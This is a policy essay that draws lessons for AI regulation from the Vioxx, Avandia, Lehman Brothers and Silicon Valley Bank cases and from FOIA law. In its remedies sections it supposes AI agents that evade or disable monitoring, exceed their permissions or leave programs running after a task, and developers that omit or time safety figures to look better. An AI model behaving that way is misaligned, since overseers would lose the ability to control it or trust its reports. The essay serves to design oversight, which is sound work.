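The FDA received the VIGOR findings in June 2000 but did not change the drug's label until April 11, 2002. Senator Chuck Grassley (2004) complained that Merck marketed Vioxx aggressively during those 22 months, while most doctors and patients knew little of the danger. The change took so long partly because the FDA could not dictate a label's wording. An FDA official told senators that the agency had needed more than a year to negotiate the new text with Merck, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Authority To Require Rx Label Changes Would Be "Helpful," Kweder Says*.

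David Graham, an FDA scientist, thought the label change achieved nothing. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, he pointed out that the FDA had not put the new information in the "Warnings" section and that doctors went on prescribing the high dose as often as before.

Some outsiders did use what the FDA had published. *Reporting bias in medical research* cites a 2002 analysis that used unpublished VIGOR data in the FDA's reports and found a statistically significant increase in serious events involving blood clots.

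The trial that ended the dispute was APPROVe, in which Merck tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. It compared Vioxx with a placebo, so nobody could attribute a difference to naproxen. The trial's data monitoring committee recommended stopping it early, and Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, as the cardiologist Steven Nissen recounted in *ADAPT* (2006). Vioxx had roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack or stroke. The increase appeared after 18 months of treatment, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

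*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* estimates 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 Vioxx patients. Multiplying this by the drug's 80 million users gives about 1.3 million extra heart attacks or strokes worldwide. That figure is probably much too high, because many people took Vioxx only briefly.

### Two counts of the same deaths

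Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses documents from the lawsuits to compare what Merck calculated with what it sent the FDA. The paper concentrates on two trials that compared 25 mg of Vioxx a day with a placebo. One followed 692 people with Alzheimer's for a year. The other enrolled 1,457 people with milder memory problems and eventually ran for up to four years.

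In April 2001 a Merck statistician counted the deaths by the "intention-to-treat" method, which includes everyone assigned to a treatment, even people who have stopped taking it. People in the Vioxx group were about three times as likely to die (a hazard ratio of 2.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.55 to 5.77). In July Merck sent the FDA a safety report that counted the deaths differently:

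| Trial | Internal count, April 2001 | Count sent to the FDA, July 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 13 on Vioxx, 3 on placebo | 14 on Vioxx, 8 on placebo |
| Longer | 21 on Vioxx, 9 on placebo | 15 on Vioxx, 9 on placebo |
| Total | 34 on Vioxx, 12 on placebo | 29 on Vioxx, 17 on placebo |

For the shorter trial, the July count continued for three months after the trial ended, which added five placebo deaths and one Vioxx death. For the longer trial, Merck apparently left out anyone who died more than 14 days after stopping treatment. This removed six Vioxx deaths and no placebo deaths from the count. The report concluded that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk from the drug.

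The July figures were not necessarily false. Psaty and Kronmal acknowledge that counting only events during treatment can be the better method if a drug does harm only while people are taking it. But Merck's plan for these trials called for intention-to-treat analysis of safety, and its July report did not clearly explain how the company had calculated the figures.

FDA officials noticed a problem even in the more favourable version of the data. In December 2001 they asked Merck whether the people overseeing the longer trial knew about the excess deaths in the shorter one. Merck answered that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". But a month before the FDA's letter, Merck had circulated internal meeting slides showing a statistically significant increase in deaths by either method of counting.

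Merck also told the FDA that the longer trial had no data monitoring committee, and that it had not given the mortality data to the review boards because it did not believe there was a safety issue. The trial continued for about two more years, and another 20 people in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group died in that time. Merck sent the FDA its intention-to-treat data in 2003, about two years after the statistician's memo, without detailed analysis or comment. Articles about the two trials, published in 2004 and 2005, described Vioxx as "well tolerated".

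Richard Kronmal had been a paid expert for people suing Merck, so he was not neutral. But the April and July counts both come from Merck's own documents, and anyone can compare them. The case is strong evidence that a company can mislead a regulator through its choice of method, without inventing data.

Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx, without admitting fault. In 2011 it agreed to pay another $950 million to settle government cases about its marketing. It pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, but not to withholding safety data.

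### What GSK and the FDA knew about Avandia

Avandia (rosiglitazone) lowers blood sugar, and the FDA approved it in 1999 mainly on that evidence, although small studies before approval had found that it raised "bad" cholesterol. According to *Rosiglitazone*, an article critical of regulators, those studies had also found more heart problems among people taking the drug, an increase that fell just short of statistical significance. European authorities insisted on a larger trial, RECORD, to monitor patients' heart health after the drug went on sale.

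GSK later pooled the results of its own trials. The first analysis, finished in the autumn of 2005, covered 11,586 people and found a 29% higher risk of ischaemia, a shortage of blood reaching the heart. The second, from the summer of 2006, covered 14,237 people and found a 31% higher risk. These figures come from the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010), for which investigators reviewed more than 250,000 pages of documents.

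GSK gave the unfavourable analyses to the FDA and posted the results on its website, where a determined researcher could have found them. But neither the company nor the agency warned doctors or patients, most of whom did not know the results existed. The FDA explained that the pooled results conflicted with an observational study and another large trial.

### An analysis by outsiders

In 2007 Nissen and a statistician colleague, Kathy Wolski, made the risk widely known with their paper *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*. GSK had offered Nissen data on individual patients only if one of its own statisticians did the analysis, and he refused. He and Wolski relied on published summaries instead. They screened 116 trials and included 42, with about 28,000 participants.

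Nissen and Wolski counted 86 heart attacks among people taking Avandia and 72 in the comparison groups. The Avandia groups were larger, so the proportions were nearly equal. But adding up patients from different trials can mislead, because some trials enrolled people at much higher risk or gave the drug to a larger share of their patients. They therefore compared the groups within each trial and combined the results. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with Avandia (an odds ratio of 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98). For deaths from heart and circulatory disease, the odds ratio was 1.64, but the interval ran from 0.98 to 2.74, so chance could more easily explain the difference.

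Of the 42 trials, Nissen and Wolski had found 35 through a register on GSK's website, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal. GSK had started posting results partly because of a lawsuit. In 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company for allegedly hiding trial results about its antidepressant Paxil, and it agreed in the settlement to publish summaries of its trials. A post on the NEJM blog later asked what would have happened to the Avandia evidence without that agreement.

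One of the journal's reviewers, who was also a GSK consultant, leaked the article to the company almost three weeks before publication. According to the Senate Finance Committee, a GSK statistician checked the calculations and found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings". GSK's head of research told colleagues that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all reached comparable conclusions about ischaemia. When the article came out, GSK publicly said it strongly disagreed and cited RECORD as more rigorous evidence. Yet GSK had noted in its own documents in 2004 and 2005 that far fewer people in RECORD were having heart problems than expected, which made the trial less able to detect a difference.

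The Senate investigators argued that GSK had known of a possible risk for years and should have given patients and the FDA sufficient warning. GSK replied that the investigators had cherry-picked documents and misrepresented its efforts to inform regulators, doctors and patients. The investigators' report has persuasive evidence that GSK's public statements were more confident than its private ones. It is less convincing on concealment from the FDA, because the agency had received the pooled analyses. In July 2010, *GlaxoSmithKline Hid Negative Avandia Data* (Walker, 2010) covered a separate accusation that the company had hidden negative trial results more than a decade earlier.

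### The guilty plea

In July 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to failing to report safety data about Avandia, and to two marketing offences involving other drugs. Between 2001 and 2007 it had left data out of the periodic reports that the FDA uses to spot trends in a drug's safety. The missing data included results from two studies that GSK had started because European regulators were worried about Avandia's effects on the heart. However, the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012) acknowledges that GSK had given the FDA the same data "in other forms".

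The FDA had the results somewhere in its files, but not in the reports where officials would look for a pattern, so the offence was not quite the same as hiding data from the government. An AI regulator could have similar trouble if a developer described ten worrying episodes in ten separate notices and mentioned none of them in its quarterly report.

The fine for this offence was $242.6 million, about 7% of Avandia's worldwide sales in 2006. It was part of a $3 billion resolution, which also included $657 million for allegedly misleading claims about Avandia's safety. The Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* notes that the civil claims were only allegations and that nobody had determined whether GSK was liable. GSK also agreed to publish its final trial protocols and all its studies in humans, including those with bad results.

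### A risk that remained in dispute

Later evidence made Avandia look less dangerous than it had in 2007. The RECORD trial compared Avandia with older diabetes drugs in 4,447 people. After five and a half years, the two groups were almost equally likely to be hospitalised for or die of heart and circulatory disease, according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. The hazard ratio for heart attacks alone was 1.14, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.63. The trial had too few heart attacks to rule out either no increase in risk or an increase as large as Nissen and Wolski had estimated.

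Patients and doctors in RECORD knew who was taking which drug, which could have affected what they reported. After the FDA severely restricted Avandia in 2010, independent experts re-examined the trial's evidence. The Medical Letter's *Rosiglitazone (Avandia) Unbound* reports that they also found no significant difference in deaths from heart disease, heart attacks or strokes. In November 2013, the FDA decided to lift the prescribing restrictions. PACE-CME's *FDA lifts certain safety restrictions on use of diabetes drug rosiglitazone* (2013) quotes the head of the FDA's drug centre as saying that "our level of concern is considerably reduced". The FDA (2015) removed the last special requirements two years later.

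Statisticians had also questioned the 2007 analysis. Most of its trials were short and recorded few heart attacks, and the increase was not statistically significant under some other methods of combining them, according to *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*. After the FDA's decision, other researchers obtained data on individual patients in 33 trials, mainly through a data-sharing website that GSK used. They found a 33% higher risk of a combined outcome that included heart attacks, heart failure and death, Managed Healthcare Executive reports. Heart failure, already a known side effect, accounted for much of the increase.

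Nissen and Wolski may therefore have overestimated the risk of heart attacks. But they had described the weaknesses of their analysis and asked GSK to release the underlying data so that others could improve on it.

### Remedies for an AI regulator

Each way of withholding data needs a different remedy, and a fine for false statements would deal with few of them:

| Problem | How it could happen at an AI developer | Possible remedy |
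|---|---|---|
| Data never sent | The company runs a test for sabotage, gets a bad result and leaves the test out of its report | A list of planned tests, filed before they begin |
| Data sent late | Researchers find a problem in March, and the company reports it in December | A deadline that starts when an employee first records the result |
| A flattering analysis | The company counts what an agent did during its assigned task, but not what programs it left running did afterwards | Rules for counting, fixed before the test, and access to the original logs |
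| Data that only the regulator sees | Officials know that one company's agents evade monitoring far more often than others do, but outside researchers do not | Public summaries that use common definitions |

Filing a list of tests in advance would work much like the public register of drug trials. It would be less reliable for AI, because a drug trial needs hospitals and patients, whereas a developer can run a test in an afternoon without telling anyone. A regulator could still require advance filing for the tests a safety case depends on, and let inspectors search the company's records for other tests.

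Fixed rules for counting would probably help most with reports on research automation. A company might report that AI wrote 40% of its training code, but the share might be 70% if it included AI-written code that a person had lightly edited. Both figures could be honest, but a company free to choose between them each quarter could make automation appear unchanged while it was growing quickly.

### Outside analysis of AI reports

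The Avandia case is a good argument against letting only the regulator see reports. The FDA had GSK's pooled analyses and did not warn the public. It added a prominent warning about heart risks in 2007, after Nissen and Wolski had published their own pooled analysis. The FDA was also analysing the trials and might eventually have acted without them, but publication made it harder for the agency to wait and let other scientists check the analysis for mistakes.

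Outside analysis can also cause false alarms. In July 2007 FDA scientists estimated that Avandia was associated with about 83,000 extra heart attacks since its launch, but that figure looks doubtful after the re-examination of RECORD. An AI company might reasonably fear that a crude comparison of incident counts would damage its reputation before anyone had better data. A developer that looked harder for sabotage would find more, and could appear more dangerous than a careless rival. To reduce this problem, the regulator could publish the number of real attempts alongside how often each company's monitors caught the planted sabotage that Chan and colleagues propose.

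Nissen and Wolski worked from the number of patients in each group and the number who had heart attacks or died, and did not need any manufacturing secrets. The AI equivalents might be how many hours agents worked, how often they exceeded their permissions and what share of their work a person checked. A company could publish these figures without revealing its algorithms, though a rival might still learn something from the number of hours. Under ARI's blueprint, outsiders could learn that automation was rising across the industry, but not which company was responsible.

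For more sensitive data, an AI law could give approved researchers access in a secure facility and guarantee their right to publish their conclusions. The later analysis of Avandia's 33 trials shows that independent researchers can work with detailed company records without making them public. The regulator should choose the researchers and approve redactions, because GSK's offer to Nissen would have left the company in control of the analysis.

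AI developers' internal documents are also less likely to become public through lawsuits. The public learned about Merck's April 2001 memo because people who had taken Vioxx sued the company and obtained its files. If a developer's internal models gradually became harder to control, there might be no injured customers to bring a lawsuit until it was too late to do much about the problem. Without published data, outsiders might need a whistleblower to learn that the company's reports were misleading.

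## Do supervisors act on what they can see? Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank

The FDA had GSK's analyses of Avandia and did not warn the public. Bank supervisors work much more closely with the firms they oversee than drug reviewers do, so banking is a fairer test of whether officials act on what they learn. Officials from two federal agencies monitored the investment bank Lehman Brothers on site for six months before it went bankrupt in September 2008. Examiners had repeatedly criticised the management of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in writing before it failed in March 2023.

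### How Repo 105 worked

A repurchase agreement, or repo, is a short-term loan secured on bonds or other securities. A firm hands over the securities for cash and agrees to buy them back for slightly more. Accountants normally treat the cash as borrowed money rather than the proceeds of a sale, because the firm will get the securities back and still gains or loses if their price changes. Both the securities and the debt therefore stay on the firm's balance sheet.

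Lenders usually ask for securities worth a little more than the cash they lend, in case the price falls. In deals it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, which was more than lenders normally required. Under the accounting rules, a firm kept control of its securities if the cash it received would cover nearly all the cost of replacing them. Because $100 would not replace $105 of bonds, Lehman said it had given up control and booked the deals as sales.

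Suppose a firm has $2,000 of assets and $100 of equity, so its assets are 20 times its equity. It raises $100 through an ordinary repo and uses the cash to repay another loan. It has replaced one debt with another, and the ratio is still 20. If it books the same deal as a Repo 105 sale, it removes $105 of bonds from its balance sheet and adds a $5 asset for the agreement to buy them back. After repaying the other loan, it reports assets of $1,900 and a ratio of 19. A week or so later it borrows again, buys back the bonds, and the ratio returns to 20.

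Lehman did this at the end of each quarter, just before it had to report its finances. Investors were watching its net leverage ratio, which divided its assets, minus certain items such as securities it held as collateral, by its tangible equity. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, the result of a court-ordered investigation into the bankruptcy, calculated the ratio with and without Repo 105:

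| End of quarter | Assets removed | Reported ratio | Ratio without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

In May 2008 Lehman's tangible equity was about $27.2 billion, so removing $50.4 billion of assets lowered its leverage ratio by just over 1.8. Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had noted that a change of 0.1 was usually material.

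Repo 105 lowered the reported ratio by nearly the same amount each quarter, so most of the improvement between November and May was real. An official who watched only the trend would have had no reason to suspect that each reported figure was too low.

Lehman needed the help because it owned property loans it could not sell without large losses. Selling them cheaply would also have made investors doubt the value it put on the rest. It could not find anyone to accept these loans in Repo 105 deals either, so it used securities that were easy to sell. The deals cost more than ordinary repos with the same securities, and Valukas concluded that their purpose was to improve the published accounts.

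### Lawyers, auditors and internal warnings

Lehman began using Repo 105 in about 2001. It could not find an American law firm willing to confirm that the deals were true sales under American law. Linklaters, a London law firm, gave Lehman's European company, also in London, an opinion that they were true sales under English law. When Lehman's American companies wanted to use Repo 105, they sent their securities to the European company, which did the deal for them.

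Valukas did not decide whether the accounting complied with the technical rules. He concluded that a court could find Lehman's accounts materially misleading either way, because Lehman told investors that it treated all repos as financing and never disclosed the deals. An AI developer could likewise follow a reporting rule's definitions exactly and still mislead the regulator.

Many people inside Lehman knew about the Repo 105 deals. Managers had set a limit on their total value, and another rule was meant to keep the amount at the end of a period from exceeding 120% of the daily average. Valukas could find no business reason for these rules except to keep the deals from attracting attention. Lehman broke them anyway, exceeding its $25 billion limit by about $25 billion in each of the first two quarters of 2008. Bart McDade, who became Lehman's president that June, had called Repo 105 "another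 drug we r on" in an April email.

Martin Kelly, the global financial controller, warned two successive chief financial officers that the deals had no substance and could damage Lehman's reputation if they became known. Matthew Lee, a senior vice president, told Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, about the deals in June 2008. Valukas found enough evidence to support a malpractice claim against the firm for not passing Lee's allegations to the board's audit committee.

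Lehman's managers had the kind of access an outside supervisor would want. John Feraca, who ran one of the desks that arranged the firm's funding, told Valukas that staff reported the Repo 105 numbers internally every day and that "there was transparency, but there was no stoppage".

### What regulators knew about Lehman

The SEC was Lehman's main regulator, under a programme that Lehman and four other investment banks had joined voluntarily. Naked Capitalism's *Lehman* (2010) points out that the SEC had no statutory authority over Lehman's parent company. In March 2008, after the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also sent staff to monitor Lehman. The New York Fed was now lending to investment banks and wanted to know whether they could repay.

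None of the SEC or New York Fed officials whom Valukas interviewed had known about Repo 105. An Office of Thrift Supervision examination report covered Lehman's repos but did not mention Repo 105. Courthouse News' *Collapse of Lehman Bros. Examined* instead reports that Valukas told Congress regulators had known about Repo 105 in June 2008. Valukas's report is more reliable on this point because it describes the interviews official by official.

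It is less clear that the officials would have acted if they had known about Lehman's use of Repo 105. Timothy Geithner, who led the New York Fed at the time, said Repo 105 would have been a "huge issue" at a bank it supervised. Matthew Eichner, who worked on the SEC's programme, said his team put little weight on leverage ratios and would not have taken the figures as a sign that something was terribly wrong.

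Supervisors could have found the deals without being told about them. Lehman's balance sheet was larger in the middle of a month than at the end, so supervisors would have seen the pattern if they had asked for daily figures. Lehman staff also believed that no other large firm was still using such deals. Officials who compared how several banks accounted for their repos might have noticed that Lehman was the exception.

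Officials knew more about Lehman's liquidity pool, the cash and easily sold securities it would need if lenders stopped renewing their loans. The pool mattered more to Lehman's survival than its leverage ratio did. According to *Lehman board was kept in the dark about dwindling liquidity*, Lehman did not tell analysts or its own board that it had pledged billions of dollars of the pool to its clearing banks and other firms and could not readily use that money. On September 10, 2008, Lehman reported a pool of about $41 billion. Two days later, less than $2 billion of it could quickly be turned into cash.

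Regulators had learned in the summer that Lehman was counting some pledged assets in its liquidity pool. The New York Fed reduced the pool in its own calculations but did not ask Lehman to correct the figure it published. Officials had also tested whether Lehman could survive a run by its lenders. The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010) quotes the examiner's account that the SEC left the design of these stress tests to the New York Fed. Lehman failed two tests based on the collapse of Bear Stearns, then another with revised assumptions. It passed a test of its own. No agency seems to have required Lehman to act on the results.

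One reason was that neither agency was clearly responsible. The SEC was Lehman's main regulator, but it had a weak legal position and deferred to the New York Fed on stress tests. The New York Fed saw itself as a lender and Lehman as the SEC's responsibility. Officials also had few good options by then. Forcing Lehman to publish a smaller figure for its liquidity pool could have started the run they feared, and one official told the examiner, "We were tied to the mast here". This explains their caution in August 2008 better than it explains why they had not pressed Lehman to raise more money in the spring.

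### The legal outcome

Valukas found "colorable" claims, meaning claims with enough evidence to deserve a hearing in court, against Lehman's former chief executive, Richard Fuld, and three former chief financial officers. He found another against Ernst & Young for professional negligence. Many former executives said they had not known how large the Repo 105 deals were, although internal documents showed that many of them had received regular reports.

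Neither prosecutors nor the SEC brought a case against any Lehman executive. Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, agreed to pay $99 million to settle a lawsuit by investors and, in 2015, $10 million to settle one by New York's attorney general. Neither settlement included a finding of wrongdoing. The lawyers' opinion and the auditor's approval made it harder to prove that any executive had meant to deceive investors. AI developers could get similar protection by getting an outside firm to approve a misleading way of counting.

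### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

SVB's customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors. It took in a great deal of their money when interest rates were low and put much of it into long-term bonds, which lost value when rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities and a plan to raise capital. Depositors withdrew $40 billion the next day and were expected to ask for another $100 billion the day after, according to the Senate Banking Committee. California's bank regulator closed SVB on March 10. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific.

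The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review seven weeks later, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. It included examination letters and ratings that would normally have stayed confidential. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, whereas similar banks had around 10, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The main steps in the examiners' escalation were:

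- **Late 2021:** They issued six findings on how SVB managed its liquidity.
- **May 2022:** They issued three more, on weak oversight by the board, risk management and internal audit.
- **August 2022:** They rated its governance and controls deficient, which restricted its growth, and began to prepare an informal enforcement agreement.
- **November 2022:** They issued a finding on how SVB modelled its interest-rate risk and planned to lower the related rating.
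- **March 2023:** SVB failed before they had finished either the agreement or the downgrade.

Examiners noted weaknesses in how SVB handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. The total of 31 findings slightly overstates how much they had foreseen, because the Federal Reserve's list includes findings about sanctions checks, software development and outside suppliers, none of which caused the run.

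SVB tried to make its figures look better. In 2022, when its own model showed more interest-rate risk than its limits allowed, the bank changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits. The measured risk fell, although the bank had sold nothing. But the examiners already knew that SVB's risk management was poor, so the change did not deceive them in the way that Repo 105 deceived Lehman's investors.

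In 2022 and again in January 2023, the Federal Reserve also warned SVB's outside auditor, KPMG, about "foundational weaknesses" in the bank's internal auditing, according to National Mortgage News' *Senate report*. KPMG still approved SVB's accounts. Depositors and investors could read KPMG's opinion but not the examiners' letters.

### Why the examiners were slow

The 2023 review gave four causes for the failure. SVB's directors and managers did not manage its risks. Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable it had become as it grew. When they found problems, they did not make sure the bank fixed them quickly enough. Finally, the Federal Reserve had weakened its supervision after a 2018 law eased the rules for midsize banks. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

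The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General partly agreed. Its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the Fed's approach to supervising regional banks had not changed as SVB's risks changed. SVB got a larger team of examiners only after it had outgrown the regional category, and the new team needed time to understand the bank.

American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon* criticized the review for blaming the 2018 reforms instead of inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate increases. Central Banking's *Fed’s Bowman questions Barr’s bank failures report* recounts that Michelle Bowman, a fellow governor, said the review was the work of one board member and that the others had not reviewed it before publication. According to Campbell (2026), in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, Aaron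 Klein of the Brookings Institution complained that the review left out an obvious conflict of interest. SVB's chief executive had sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, whose staff supervised SVB.

Bowman later took over Barr's role and hired a consulting firm, Starling, to investigate again. She announced Starling's first findings in a speech on September 18, 2026, but the Federal Reserve did not release the full report at the time (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). The findings were mainly an assessment of three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. It found that examiners thought doing nothing was personally safer than risking a mistake, and that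 it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Starling did not think the 2018 law had caused the delays.

Starling's second report, in November, was somewhat less critical of the examiners, finding that they had taken substantial action but that none of it had fixed SVB's vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that Starling blamed the division of authority between the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. Three of the four people who had led supervision described the job as an executive one, while the fourth thought authority was shared. CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026) adds that Starling considered these problems persistent and not specific to particular officials or policies. Starling's final report is due in early 2027.

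Barr and Bowman each had a stake in which explanation was accepted. Barr had been in charge of supervision for the eight months before the failure, and Bowman had voted for the looser rules. In a letter to Bowman published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators worried that the new review was an attempt to shift blame away from deregulation. But the two explanations could both be true, because an examiner who already feared making a mistake would become more hesitant after hearing that superiors wanted more evidence. Both reviews found that supervisors had enough information to do more than they did, which is the point that matters most for AI.

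The Federal Reserve now requires examination teams to report monthly to its supervision leaders on any matter where the teams were unsure whether to act. This should help, because an examiner can raise a concern without having to prove it first. But Bowman has cut the central supervision division by about 30%, so fewer people may be available to follow up. Supervision has also focused more narrowly on material financial risks since 2025. Had that focus applied at SVB, it could have pushed examiners towards interest rates sooner, but it could also have made it harder to criticise the bank's weak governance in 2021, when rates were low and its bonds had not yet lost much value.

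### What a duty to act would require

At Lehman, officials received a leverage ratio that looked accurate but was not. At SVB, they wrote accurate warnings but kept them private and did not make the bank act on them in time. These problems need different remedies, and better access to information would have helped much more with the first than the second.

An AI developer could copy Lehman's timing. Suppose people review 60% of AI-written code changes during the first 12 weeks of a quarter. In the last week, the developer slows its agents down so that people can review 90%. If the regulator asks for the figure at the end of the quarter, the developer can truthfully report 90%, although the figure for the whole quarter is no more than about 62%. The regulator should therefore ask for weekly figures and sometimes ask for the figure on a given date without warning. It could also compare how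 developers count, in case only one of them uses an unusual method.

To address a problem like SVB's, the law would need to specify what officials must do about a serious finding. American banking law already has one such duty. Since 1991, bank regulators have had to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital ratio falls below set levels. SVB never triggered these steps because the rules let it leave most of the fall in its bonds' value out of its capital, so it still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed. A similar duty for AI would depend on a reliable measure to trigger it, and AI has no agreed measure comparable even to this flawed one.

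Requiring a decision would be more practical. If a serious finding remained open after, say, 60 days, a named official would have to order a remedy or explain in writing why none was needed. At Lehman and SVB, several officials could each assume that the decision was somebody else's. ARI's blueprint splits the work between model testers and an oversight team, so it would need to specify who decides when they disagree. An inspector general could also check the written explanation. After Davis-Besse, the NRC took a year to write down why it had dropped its shutdown order.

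The law could go further and attach automatic restrictions to open findings. For example, an open finding about an AI agent's ability to disable its monitoring could stop the developer from giving that agent new permissions until the finding is resolved, much as a clinical hold stays in force until the FDA lifts it. SVB's deficient rating worked a little like this by restricting the bank's growth, but the bank had already bought the dangerous bonds. The restriction would have to cover the activity that creates the risk. Examiners who know that a finding will automatically stop a company's work may also hesitate to write it. They would be less reluctant if the restriction were temporary and the company could quickly appeal to a senior official.

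We cannot tell from these two failures how often supervisors ignore what they know. The public rarely hears about problems that examiners persuade a bank to fix, whereas a major collapse leads to investigations that make supervisory records public. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) noted that the 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank had released formerly confidential supervisory information, but only after the bank had failed. For AI, disclosure after a failure might come too late to be useful. A regulator could instead publish how many serious findings each developer had left unresolved past the deadline, without describing them. Publishing this number for a bank might start a run, but an AI developer's customers and investors could use it to press for fixes even if the regulator hesitated.

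## Can reports to the government be kept secret?

Once an AI developer sends a report to a federal agency, anyone can ask the agency for a copy. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to release their records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. Companies mostly rely on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. This exemption would protect a new training method well but might not protect an account of a model that evaded its monitors.

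### From request to lawsuit

A dispute about workforce data shows how an agency handles a request. Until recently, most federal contractors with 50 or more employees had to tell the Department of Labor each year how many people they employed, by job category, sex and race. The Ninth Circuit's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025) recounts what happened when a nonprofit news organisation wanted the figures:

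1. The Center for Investigative Reporting asked for reports that contractors had filed between 2016 and 2020.
2. The Department thought Exemption 4 might apply, so it notified the contractors and let them object.
3. It released the reports of contractors that did not object, and withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 that did.
4. The Center sued. In court, the agency had to prove that the exemption applied.
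5. A judge ordered the Department to release the reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the order in July 2025.

The government did not ask the court to reconsider, and the ruling became final that December (Mitchell, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Decision On EEO-1 Reports Is In*).

The contractors could object, but the Department made the decision. If it had decided to release the reports, they could have sued to stop it in what lawyers call a "reverse FOIA" case. Objections also need evidence. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* cites a 2021 case in which a judge disregarded most of the companies' objections because nobody had sworn to them. An AI developer would need to explain under oath how it keeps the information private, for instance by limiting which staff can see it.

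### When information is confidential

FOIA does not define "confidential". The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies, set a test in *National Parks* (1974). The National Park Service required companies that ran businesses in its parks to submit their audits, and a conservation group asked to see them. The court decided that information was confidential if its release would probably either make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or substantially harm the company's competitive position. Since the companies had to submit their audits, the court saw little danger that they would stop, so the case depended on whether release would cause competitive harm.

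The D.C. Circuit made an exception for voluntary reports in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, collected candid comments from plant workers, wrote analyses of significant events and gave them to the NRC on condition that the agency did not pass them on. Critical Mass, a campaign group, asked for the reports in 1984. The court ruled seven to four that information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not normally publish it.

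The NRC could have forced plant operators to hand over the reports, but a trial judge thought reports written under compulsion would be less candid, accurate and timely. In an earlier round of the case, appeals judges had asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on whether secrecy affected what they told INPO. The 1992 rule made that testimony unnecessary, so the courts decided the best-known American case on secrecy and candour without testing whether secrecy made employees more candid.

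In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test. The case began with a request for data on food-stamp purchases at individual grocery stores, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*. The Court consulted dictionaries from when Congress passed FOIA, which defined "confidential" as "private" or "secret" and didn't mention competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

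The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary, because the Department of Agriculture had long promised stores that it would protect their data. The Department of Justice notes that some judges have since treated a missing assurance as only one factor, while others have assumed that an assurance is required. Courts have generally refused to call information confidential if the agency had told companies that it would publish it. An AI regulator could avoid most of this uncertainty by promising confidentiality on its reporting form.

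A developer could weaken its claim to confidentiality by regularly publishing the results of sabotage tests on its public models. A journalist could then argue that the developer does not customarily keep such results private. The developer might reply that it has never published results for internal models, but its lawyers might still advise it to publish less.

### What harm the agency must foresee

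In 2016, Congress also barred agencies from withholding information unless another law prohibits its release or the agency reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. The Supreme Court's 2019 decision did not settle how this condition applies to Exemption 4.

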